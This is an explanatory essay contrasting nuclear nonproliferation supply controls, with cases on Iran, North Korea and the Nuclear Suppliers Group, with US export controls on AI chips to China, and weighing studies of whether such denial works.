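# Preventing acquisition and preserving a lead: two aims of supply-side controls on nuclear technology and AI chips

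## What supply-side controls are and the two aims they can serve

A supply-side control restricts what a state or a firm can buy. Usually, a company that wants to export a sensitive item must first apply to its own government for a license, which the government can refuse or grant with conditions. Governments have controlled nuclear materials and equipment this way for more than half a century. Since October 2022, the United States has applied similar controls to the computer chips used for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to keep them from China.

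Because nuclear and chip controls look alike, people who write about AI often borrow from the nuclear case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, some of which treat advanced chips as the counterpart of the uranium and plutonium in a bomb. But nuclear controls aim to keep a state from ever getting a first weapon, while chip controls aim to preserve a lead over a country that already builds advanced AI.

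### Restricting supply versus changing what a state wants

A government worried about another state's weapons can also try to reduce demand for them. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins distinguishes supply-side measures, which restrict the availability of a technology, from demand-side measures, which try to influence whether a government sees having a weapon as in its national interest. Jenkins is a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He writes that the choice between the two approaches has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945.

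Demand-side measures try to reduce a state's desire for nuclear weapons. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who wants policy to rely more on such measures, named two motives in an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*. Some states seek the bomb because they feel threatened, and the remedy is to reduce the threat. Others seek it for status, which Kemp thinks is harder to deal with. He suggests strengthening the norm against nuclear weapons, so that a leader who pursues them earns contempt at home and abroad instead of admiration.

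Supply-side measures are meant to change a state's access to a technology, while demand-side measures are meant to change its desire for it, and either can involve transferring goods. After Iran suspended its enrichment program in November 2003, diplomats offered it guaranteed reactor fuel and reactor technology (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). This was a demand-side measure because it addressed Iran's stated reason for wanting to make fuel at home. It failed, and Iran resumed enrichment in January 2006. Supply controls can also affect demand unintentionally. Wood and colleagues think that efforts to keep states from getting centrifuges, together with the machines' link to the bomb, helped make centrifuges a symbol of power in the Middle East.

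### Preventing acquisition and preserving a lead

Suppose a state without nuclear weapons plans to build a few nuclear power stations and asks a foreign company for centrifuges, the machines that prepare uranium for reactor fuel. The request may be honest, but according to Wood and colleagues, a centrifuge plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could instead make the uranium for dozens of weapons a year. The company's government therefore refuses. Its aim is preventing acquisition, which means keeping a state from ever gaining a capability it lacks. A first nuclear weapon is the standard example of a threshold, a level of capability at which the strategic situation changes sharply, because neighbors and rivals have to treat a state very differently once it has even one bomb.

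China already has advanced AI, so export controls cannot keep China from acquiring it. The country has leading AI laboratories, and one of its companies, Huawei, sells its own AI chips. The United States still refuses to sell China the best chips in order to preserve a lead, which means keeping a rival that already has a capability behind in its quality or quantity. Chung's *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* states this aim openly. Chung, a former US intelligence officer who favors tighter controls, contrasts the chip controls with Cold War controls on particular weapons systems and technologies. In his account, the chip controls are meant to slow a whole technological ecosystem, maintain the American advantage and make it prohibitively expensive for China to replicate what American companies can do.

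A supplier's aim affects what it can safely sell. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, relaxed its policy on chips somewhat below the cutting edge and began to consider sales to China case by case. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the ceiling at roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The change is consistent with wanting to stay ahead, because a rival that buys second-best chips may still be behind. Selling older centrifuges would not help a supplier who wants to keep a state from getting any bomb at all, since Pakistan made the material for its first bomb with machines based on early European designs.

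The official case for the chip controls is narrower than staying ahead. BIS's latest chip rule, from November 2026, refers to foreign actors who might use American computing technology to "threaten U.S. national security" (quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, BIS has reported specific concerns that China could use advanced chips to modernize its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage. But the license requirement covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is in another country, as BIS confirmed in guidance of May 2026. If those uses were the only concern, BIS could in principle refuse sales to military buyers and allow sales to the rest.

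BIS may need rules this broad because chips sold to an acceptable buyer can later reach the Chinese military, as in cases Chung describes. The breadth of the rules therefore doesn't show what officials intend. Still, a control on every Chinese company holds back Chinese AI as a whole, and the mission statement that BIS (2026) attaches to its press releases includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". Preserving a lead is thus a fair, if incomplete, description of the controls' purpose.

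The nature of AI technology does not require this aim. Hatz's review covers a strategy by Hendrycks and colleagues that would keep dangerous AI out of the hands of rogue actors. Its aim is to prevent acquisition, as with nuclear controls, but it applies to different targets.

### The nuclear terms

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction of splitting atoms. In practice, this is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making it is the hardest step in building a bomb, according to Wood and colleagues, so supply controls concentrate on it.

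Natural uranium can't be used in a weapon because too little of it is uranium-235, the isotope (a form of the element with its own atomic weight) that a weapon requires. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* puts the share at about 0.7 percent, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Today this is usually done with gas centrifuges, tubes that spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves toward the wall. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the stream a single centrifuge produces is only about 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in its waste, so engineers connect centrifuges in stages and pass the gas from one to the next. Fuel for a typical power reactor is around 3.5 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium is 90 percent or more. The machines that make fuel can also make bomb material. By Wood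 and colleagues' figures, even first-generation centrifuges can reach weapons levels in 30 to 40 stages.

Plutonium comes from reactors, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel turns into plutonium-239. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from the used fuel. It also has a civilian purpose, since the plutonium can fuel reactors that generate electricity.

A state can therefore acquire most of what it needs for a bomb while running a lawful energy program. Building the ability to make a weapon quickly, without making one, is called hedging. Kemp told MIT News that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own have stopped short of building a weapon, apparently satisfied to have the option.

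The main legal barrier is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if that country exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China are the only countries that meet this test. Every other member promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a pledge by all members to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Under Article III, these members also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses. Safeguards are meant to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to react, and to deter it by making detection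 likely, but they don't physically prevent it.

Article III also contains the treaty's supply-side control. No member may provide fissile material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. Most nuclear trade goes ahead under this condition. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary association of 48 supplier governments, agrees on common guidelines for carrying out the condition and for exporting nuclear-related goods in general. It keeps one list of items made for nuclear use and another of dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Each government makes its own licensing decisions. The group says that almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programs outside safeguards.

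### The AI terms

The AI chips discussed here are accelerators, processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, as AI systems require. Most, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, are graphics processing units (GPUs), a name that comes from their original purpose of drawing images. Compute is the computing power available to train, test and run AI models. It depends on how many accelerators a developer can use, how well they perform and how long the developer can use them.

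Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters, or weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its output, until it performs well on a great mass of text and other data. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of accelerators weeks or months. Running a trained model takes far less compute per request, but a popular service or a large number of automated agents can use a great deal in total. A country short of compute may therefore train weaker models, or may train good ones but be unable to run them for many users.

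Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once the weights are published, a control on chips affects only how widely somebody can use the model and whether they can build the next one. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled exports of weights. The Trump administration said that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally withdrew it, including the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight.

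BIS licenses exports of dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations. The chip controls began with a rule of October 7, 2022, which covered both advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). BIS sets the limits of these controls using technical measures. The main one, total processing performance (TPP), is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The January 2026 policy on sales to China, for instance, applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data.

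Unlike fissile material, compute can be used remotely. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet. To address this, the November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a license before shipping advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is equivalent to about 570 chips at the 21,000 TPP limit.

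The Commerce Department, which administers the US controls on AI chips, also applies the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines in the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's leaflet *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. China is the main target of the chip controls, but it helps to run the nuclear controls because it is a recognized nuclear-weapon state and has taken part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004.

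### Questions that the difference in aim raises

If preventing acquisition and preserving a lead are separate aims, evidence that a control serves one may do little to show whether it serves the other.

1. What counts as success? With a first weapon there is an event to watch for, although somebody still has to decide how to count a state that hedges for decades. A lead has no such event. An analyst could track the compute ratio, which is the leader's compute divided by the rival's, or the time lag, which is how many months after the leader the rival reaches the same capability. These could disagree. Chung credits the United States with roughly ten times as many advanced AI chips as China, and that figure alone doesn't tell anyone how many months behind China is.

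2. How long must denial last? A state that gets the bomb ten years late still has the bomb, and in 1995 the members of the NPT extended their treaty indefinitely. A rival that reaches a given AI capability late has been behind in the meantime, which was the aim. But then how long does it have to stay behind, and can the controls last that long if the rival is working toward self-sufficiency, the ability to make at home what suppliers deny it?

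3. Which nuclear lessons carry over? Critics of the nuclear analogy mostly point to differences between the technologies: a bomb is a weapon, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even so, since finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The difference in aim is a separate matter. Even if chips were exactly as easy to count, guard and inspect as plutonium, a policy that worked for keeping states from a first weapon might not work for keeping China in second place.

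## How nuclear denial is meant to keep a state from its first weapon

Nuclear supply controls work mainly by causing delay. Suppliers refuse to sell the plants that make bomb material, so a state that wants the bomb has to take a slower route. Other governments can use the extra time to bargain with the state, punish it, protect it from whatever it fears, or attack its facilities.

### From refusal to delay

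Suppliers are most reluctant to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, though they may still sell the same country a reactor under safeguards. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) calls the great powers "thwarters" because they try to block sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants and to put safeguards on other sales that could help a weapons program.

One country's refusal to sell achieves little if the buyer can go to another supplier. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose among 210 groups of four to bid against each other. Suppliers who fear losing the sale will offer looser terms of use as well as lower prices. The great powers therefore have to restrain other suppliers too. Gheorghe expects them to do this best when one power dominates the world and worst when several compete.

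If every supplier refuses a state, it can build the plant itself, buy the parts illicitly or give up. Most states that persist combine several routes. Building at home is costly but protects a program from outside interference. Smuggling can supply some of what a state cannot make. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while he worked for Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment consortium, and then used his European contacts to equip a plant in Pakistan. According to Wood and colleagues, he later sold old parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. But Gheorghe considers the black market much weaker than the legal one.

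Iran's early program shows how slow this can be. Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and components in 1987 and began testing its first complete group of 164 machines in April 2006. A state that could order a finished plant from an experienced supplier would presumably have had one much sooner. Refusals don't account for all of those 19 years, because Iran itself suspended enrichment for more than two of them.

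Illicit buying should also make a program easier to detect, because every middleman is a possible informer. Iraq turned down an offer from Khan because it feared a sting operation. But with centrifuges, detection is the weakest part of the mechanism. Wood and colleagues explain that a centrifuge plant uses about as much power for its size as a food services facility, leaks very little gas and can fit in an ordinary industrial building. They think finding a secret plant from a distance is impractical without already knowing where to look. Iran's program ran in secret for more than 15 years before non-government sources revealed it in August 2002. Refusing to sell a state an enrichment plant may even lead it to enrich in secret, since a plant that Iran had bought openly would have come with safeguards.

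The delay from supply controls is useful only if governments use the time to stop the program by other means. Britain and the United States used diplomacy to persuade Muammar Qaddafi to dismantle Libya's program, and most of the equipment went to the United States. Sanctions can make it more expensive for a government to continue. A security guarantee, in which an ally promises to defend the state, addresses the fear of attack, which Gheorghe considers the main reason states want the bomb. Force can destroy what a state has already built. Supply controls do none of these things, so governments that rely on them alone may only delay the bomb.

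### Why the first weapon is the threshold

Even a crude, unreliable first nuclear weapon can change how other governments treat its owner. Before a state has one, an enemy can plan an invasion or a bombing campaign without fearing nuclear retaliation. Afterward, the enemy must consider that it might lose a city, and it can't be sure of finding and destroying the weapon first. The first weapon creates this risk, and additional weapons make it larger and harder to remove.

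How much protection one weapon gives is less clear. Gheorghe assumes that a nuclear arsenal is the best way for a state to guarantee its survival, but an arsenal is more than a single untested device that may not fit on a missile. The argument for treating the first weapon as the threshold is that enemies will be cautious even so, because the consequences of being wrong about the device are so severe.

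Officials need to raise the alarm before a state finishes a bomb, so they also need a measure of the material used to make one. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors plan their work to detect the loss of this much material.

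For example, the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent before the attacks of June 2025. This stock contains at most about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* describes it as enough for ten weapons, if Iran enriched it further.

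A state with one significant quantity still has to turn the material into a working device, and Gheorghe counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only once it has assembled or exploded one.

### Breakout time and the 2015 agreement with Iran

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, counted from the day it decided to do so. It depends on how many centrifuges the state has, how good they are and how much partly enriched uranium it has in stock. It doesn't include the time needed to build the bomb. Because it is counted from the decision, a state that never decided to start could have a breakout time of two months for ten years.

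The length matters because governments alerted by inspectors need time to agree on sanctions or prepare an attack. Wood and colleagues warned in 2008 that a centrifuge plant built for reactor fuel could begin making weapons-grade uranium within days. A large enough plant could produce the uranium for a weapon before anyone could respond.

The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China was an attempt to lengthen Iran's breakout time. Iran accepted inspections and limits on its centrifuges and uranium stock in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The Obama administration said that Iran's breakout time had been two to three months and that the agreement would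 extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years.

Those figures applied to the plants that inspectors knew about. A secret plant could have shortened the time, so the extra months depended on how well the accompanying inspections could detect one. The limits also had end dates, so the agreement allowed time for a longer-term settlement but did not provide one.

The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later went far beyond its limits. By June 2025, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could probably enrich enough uranium and build a bomb in around three to six months, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. This estimate includes the time to build the bomb, so it isn't directly comparable with the one-year breakout time from 2015, and Iran's breakout time alone must have been shorter.

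### Iran from June 2025 to late 2026

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States soon joined in, and in 12 days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating.

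US intelligence agencies then estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, about six months longer than before the strikes. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from February 28, 2026, until a truce on April 7, but Ynet reported afterward that the estimate had not changed. American strikes in that war had mostly hit conventional military targets. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, said that as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in places too deep for American bombs to reach.

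Iran may be further from a bomb than the estimate suggests. Israel has killed several of its leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former UN inspector, thinks their loss makes it much less certain that Iran could build a working device. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that damage to Iran's air defenses also reduces the threat, because Iran would find it harder to protect its nuclear sites if it rushed for a weapon.

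But the strikes also left other governments with much less information about the program. Inspectors from the IAEA had been inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks. In late June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, saying it had not condemned the attacks (for Iran's side, see Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Inspectors later returned to many of the sites that had not been bombed, but to none of those that had.

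In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know where the 440.9 kilograms were or whether Iran had diverted any of its declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It also did not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant or whether the plant contained nuclear material. An attack can thus lengthen the time a state needs to build a bomb and also make it harder to notice when the state starts. The second effect could cancel out the first. If a bomb takes nine months to build but another government learns of the decision only in the eighth, that government has little time to respond.

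The United States and Iran have not used the time to reach a deal either. In early June 2026 Trump said that Iran had agreed to let American personnel help dig out its buried nuclear material once the war ended, as Xinhua's *Trump says U.S., Iran to jointly dig out Iran's buried nuclear material* (2026) reported. By November he was suggesting that he didn't need a deal, and The Business Times wrote that negotiations to constrain the nuclear program had never got under way. More strikes seem unlikely to change this, since US intelligence analysts concluded in July that they would probably not soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

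In September, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told AFP the move was "an exercise in futility". Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any new sanctions.

As of late November 2026, nearly four decades after the first blueprints arrived, there was no public evidence that Iran had built a weapon, and Iran denies wanting one. It also remained in the NPT, although a senior clerical body, the Assembly of Experts, had called for a debate about leaving. The foreign ministry said that nobody had informed it of any decision to leave (Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). Supply controls do not fully explain why Iran has no known weapon. For years, it has been able to enrich uranium without buying a plant from anyone, and since it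 gained that ability, some mixture of its own choices, inspections, negotiated limits and force has kept it from building a bomb.

### States that stop short of a weapon

Judging nuclear denial only by whether a state has a bomb seems wrong because it ignores hedging. By that standard, denial has succeeded as well with Iran in 2026 as with a country that has never owned a centrifuge. Gheorghe treats hedging as a goal that a state may choose for its own sake. She counts a state as a hedger only if it already has plants that can readily produce fissile material but has no dedicated weapons program.

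It's often hard to tell which states are hedging. Germany and the Netherlands, which have no nuclear weapons, have hosted Urenco enrichment plants for decades, but other governments don't treat them as they treat Iran. A government's record with inspectors and its relations with its neighbors affect how others interpret the same equipment.

Iran has gained some influence as a hedger without crossing the nuclear threshold. In 2015 it obtained sanctions relief from some of the world's most powerful countries in exchange for limits on a program that had not produced a bomb. Wood and colleagues describe how the program also became a platform for winning domestic support after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was elected president. But the program also brought Iran years of sanctions and was a main reason for two wars in less than a year. On this evidence, being close to a bomb can help a state in negotiations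 but offers little of the protection that people expect from the bomb itself. Iran is only one case, and a hedger with a powerful ally might do better.

Because states can hedge, suppliers have to care about how close a state is to a bomb as well as whether it has one. In Gheorghe's account, the great powers try to stop would-be hedgers as well as would-be nuclear-weapon states. They generally don't accept selling a complete enrichment plant and relying on inspectors to catch any misuse, even though a supplier who cared only about the final step could do this. Nuclear denial resembles an effort to preserve a lead in that distance matters in both, but the distance serves a different purpose. In the nuclear case, it gives other governments time to stop a state from getting its first weapon.

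### North Korea and the purpose of controls after a first test

North Korea exploded its first nuclear device in October 2006, so supply controls can no longer keep it from a first weapon. Governments still maintain the controls, but for other purposes.

The most obvious goal is to limit how many weapons North Korea builds and how good they are. The results look poor. South Korea's defense minister put the arsenal at between 80 and 120 warheads in August 2026, according to i24NEWS's *South Korea estimates North Korea holds up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026), although Trump had cited a much lower number. North Korea also built another extension to its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon that autumn (The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026)). The IAEA has had to follow such work by satellite since North Korea expelled its inspectors in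 2009. North Korea might have built even more without the controls, but the warhead estimate and the new building don't show how much more.

Governments can also use controls and sanctions as bargaining tools. Experts quoted by The Straits Times say that North Korea wants other countries to recognize it as a nuclear state so that it can demand an end to UN economic sanctions. Many governments refuse. The EU, for instance, told the UN General Assembly that North Korea "cannot and will never have the status of a nuclear weapon State" under the NPT. If North Korea were recognized, other states might conclude that they too could build a bomb and wait for the penalties to be lifted.

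Controls also have to keep North Korea from becoming a supplier. Wood and colleagues worried that states with centrifuges and little sympathy for nonproliferation might pass the technology on to friendly governments. Controls on what leaves North Korea are still meant to keep another country from getting its first weapon.

How the United States treats North Korea is some evidence for the threshold. In 2026 the United States went to war with Iran, partly to keep it from getting a bomb, while Trump said he was eager to meet Kim Jong Un, who has dozens. This isn't conclusive, since North Korea could also do terrible damage to Seoul with ordinary artillery and has a defense treaty with China. But Kim has said he could return to talks if the United States respects his country's status as a nuclear state, which suggests he sees the weapons as a reason for others to treat him differently.

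## What nuclear supply denial achieved

The success of nuclear controls depends on how many more states would have nuclear weapons without the controls. Ten states have acquired nuclear weapons since 1945, and nine still have them; South Africa gave its weapons up. Nobody knows how many states would have them without the controls, so people who agree on every fact about the nine can still disagree about what the controls achieved.

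### Why the second number is hard to know

Early in the Cold War, many people expected nuclear weapons to spread widely, and India's test in May 1974 seemed to prove them right. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, which is a very good result compared with what they expected. But they may have overestimated how many states wanted the bomb, in which case the controls had less to prevent.

The number of states that tried to get nuclear weapons is a better starting point for judging what supply denial achieved. In her 2019 article, Gheorghe counts 24 states that had sought the bomb, sought to become hedgers or become hedgers by 2014. According to the publisher's description of her later book, *Market of Doom*, more than thirty states sought the bomb. The totals depend on what counts as trying. For instance, some scholars separate states that seriously considered a weapon, such as Sweden and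 Switzerland, from those that took important steps toward one.

If the higher figure is right, more than twenty states wanted the bomb at some point and never got it. Supply controls don't account for all of these cases, because some states changed their minds, some gave in to an ally and some ran their programs badly. The count also leaves out any state that never tried because it expected suppliers to refuse, and such a state looks the same in the historical record as one that never wanted a bomb.

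### New nuclear states before and after suppliers organized

To test whether the market for nuclear technology affected proliferation, Gheorghe identified the supplier of every research reactor, power reactor, and enrichment or reprocessing plant she could find. Her data cover about 1,700 facilities, including 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She then compared the market with the dates when states got the bomb. Seven states got it from 1945 to 1974, and two from 1975 to 1990. From 1991 to 2014, the number of nuclear-armed states had no net increase because North Korea got the bomb and South Africa gave it up.

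She attributes the slowdown to relations between the great powers. Until the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union were too hostile to restrain suppliers together, so buyers could play one seller off against another. After India's test, the two countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group and pressed France and West Germany to join. The group's guidelines of January 1976 asked members not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none. When the Cold War ended, the United States no longer needed a rival's cooperation. After the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991, Washington persuaded the group to tighten its rules again, and new buyers had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities.

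Gheorghe uses India to show how the early market worked. In 1955, while American officials were arranging to set up a reactor near Bombay, the head of India's program accepted an invitation to Moscow and kept the Americans unsure what the Soviets had offered. India got the design of its first research reactor from Britain, a larger reactor from Canada and the heavy water to run it from the United States. An American firm helped with India's reprocessing plant. India used the Canadian reactor and the reprocessing plant to make the plutonium for its 1974 test.

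South Korea tried something similar a few years later and failed. After the Nixon administration began to reduce American forces abroad, South Korea asked Canada for reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. American intelligence analysts thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years. The United States got France to agree to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea dropped the French deal. The United States also threatened to stop funding reactors it had already sold to South Korea. In January 1976 the South Korean government began to back down.

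Gheorghe's third case, Romania, is weaker evidence for controls. Romania bought five Canadian power reactors. In 1978, two years after the suppliers agreed on their guidelines, it also bought French "hot cells", shielded rooms for separating plutonium from used fuel. Romanian scientists extracted some plutonium in 1985. Gheorghe argues that tighter controls then kept Romania from going further, and it did lack foreign help to expand its laboratory into a full plant. But the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had wanted the nuclear option, fell from power in late 1989, and the country turned to a civilian program soon afterward. The change of government could by itself explain why Romania went no further.

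The dates fit Gheorghe's theory less well than they first appear to. Her seven early nuclear states include the United States and the Soviet Union, the powers that were supposed to restrain the others. Excluding those two, the world gained a nuclear state about every six years before 1975 and every eight years from 1975 to 1990. That is a small change, and it is based on seven countries. The clearer change comes after 1990, when the end of the Cold War may also have affected how many states wanted a bomb.

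Early (2020), a political scientist who reviewed the article, thinks other explanations fit the trend more easily. One is that governments followed the NPT with nuclear-weapon-free zones, a treaty against testing and a UN resolution that requires every country to control sensitive exports. These institutions grew stronger whether the world had one great power or two. The second is that suppliers learned from experience. The United States promoted nuclear technology abroad in the 1950s and only later saw how much that could help a weapons program. This second explanation still gives denial some of the credit, since suppliers who learned the lesson sold less. Gheorghe expects renewed rivalry among several great powers to break the suppliers' agreement, while Early thinks suppliers will never again be as generous as they were at the start. Early wrote that it would take 10 to 20 years to see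 who was right.

*Market of Doom* keeps the argument and the three periods and adds more countries. It presents China and Israel as early buyers that exploited competition between sellers, and Brazil and Iraq as latecomers that faced sellers acting together. Iraq is a doubtful example because, according to Wood and colleagues, a few disaffected German engineers helped it build a modified version of an old Urenco centrifuge. It was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its work.

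### Centrifuges built without foreign help

Gheorghe's argument depends on most states needing to buy an enrichment or reprocessing plant, or at least benefiting greatly from buying one. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, disputes this. He studied the history of centrifuge programs in about twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help and without materials that governments could control.

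Kemp lists more than a dozen countries that developed centrifuges independently. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on his article, quotes him as saying that 14 countries got them with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". He thinks many or most developing countries could now do the same. The design has barely changed, while ordinary machine tools and engineering skills have improved, so the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

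The first American enrichment plants help explain why governments once thought otherwise. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, which used an older method, employed 12,000 people at its peak and consumed nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By contrast, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year, according to Kemp, who is quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

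American officials had some idea of this by about 1960. In a report from the period, published by the National Security Archive in 2012, a contractor judged that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. But experts at the US Atomic Energy Commission thought that countries with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would take about eight years and need help from a more advanced country. Their forecast was for the technology of the time, and Kemp argues that such countries no longer need the help.

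Even so, real programs have often been much slower than Kemp's small plant would suggest. Iran's was one of them, even though it had foreign designs and parts. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans attributes slow programs largely to bad management. If he is right, bad management caused some of the delay that people credit to export controls.

Kemp partly agrees. He told MIT News that the remaining hard part is knowing how to run a research program, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at this because of their political and bureaucratic institutions. Controls can still add to the difficulty, because a badly run program that cannot buy a finished plant has to do its own development work, which it does badly.

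Kemp's history and Gheorghe's dates also present a puzzle, because the bomb spread more slowly after the technical barrier fell in the 1970s and 1980s. Suppliers may have closed the easy route just as the hard one was becoming easier, or fewer states may have wanted a bomb. Kemp favors the second explanation. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but built no weapons, and he thinks most such states value their economic and security ties with countries like the United States more than a bomb they don't urgently need.

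But states more determined to get the bomb, such as Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya, went abroad for help. Perhaps they could have managed alone, as Kemp's argument implies, but they evidently thought foreign help was worth the risk of discovery. That suggests controls could still slow them down. Kemp doesn't want to abolish controls either, because he thinks they help to keep better centrifuges from spreading and to block routes to the bomb that don't use centrifuges.

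### Whether peaceful nuclear aid leads to weapons

If refusing to supply nuclear technology prevents weapons, then supplying it should make them more likely. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that it does, using more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such aid were more likely to start a weapons program and to finish one, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

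Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached a different conclusion by asking a narrower question, about countries that were running or building reactors to generate electricity. From 1945 to 2009, 28 such countries never pursued a weapon. He then compared countries with and without energy programs from 1954 to 2000, using about 6,200 observations, each covering one country in one year.

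| Energy program in a given year | Chance of starting a weapons program the next year |
|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |

Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialized, which makes a weapons program easier with or without reactors. This may be why the last two rows seem to support Fuhrmann. When Miller took wealth and industry into account, countries with energy programs had about 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons program, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Countries with substantial industrial capacity had about seven times the odds of those without it. Across nine versions of the analysis, Miller found no clear effect of energy programs, and in seven the estimate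 pointed toward fewer weapons programs.

Nuclear energy programs didn't clearly help states finish a bomb either. Of the 17 countries that pursued a weapon after 1954, four of the nine with an energy program succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. With so few cases, counting North Korea as having had an energy program would change the success rates to 50 percent with a program and under 30 percent without.

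The two studies differ mainly because they measure different things. The agreements Fuhrmann counts cover research, training and materials as well as power stations. More than twenty countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor, so they count as recipients of aid in his study and as countries without an energy program in Miller's. Some of the link Fuhrmann found may also exist even if the aid itself had little effect, because a government considering a weapon has a reason to seek nuclear cooperation.

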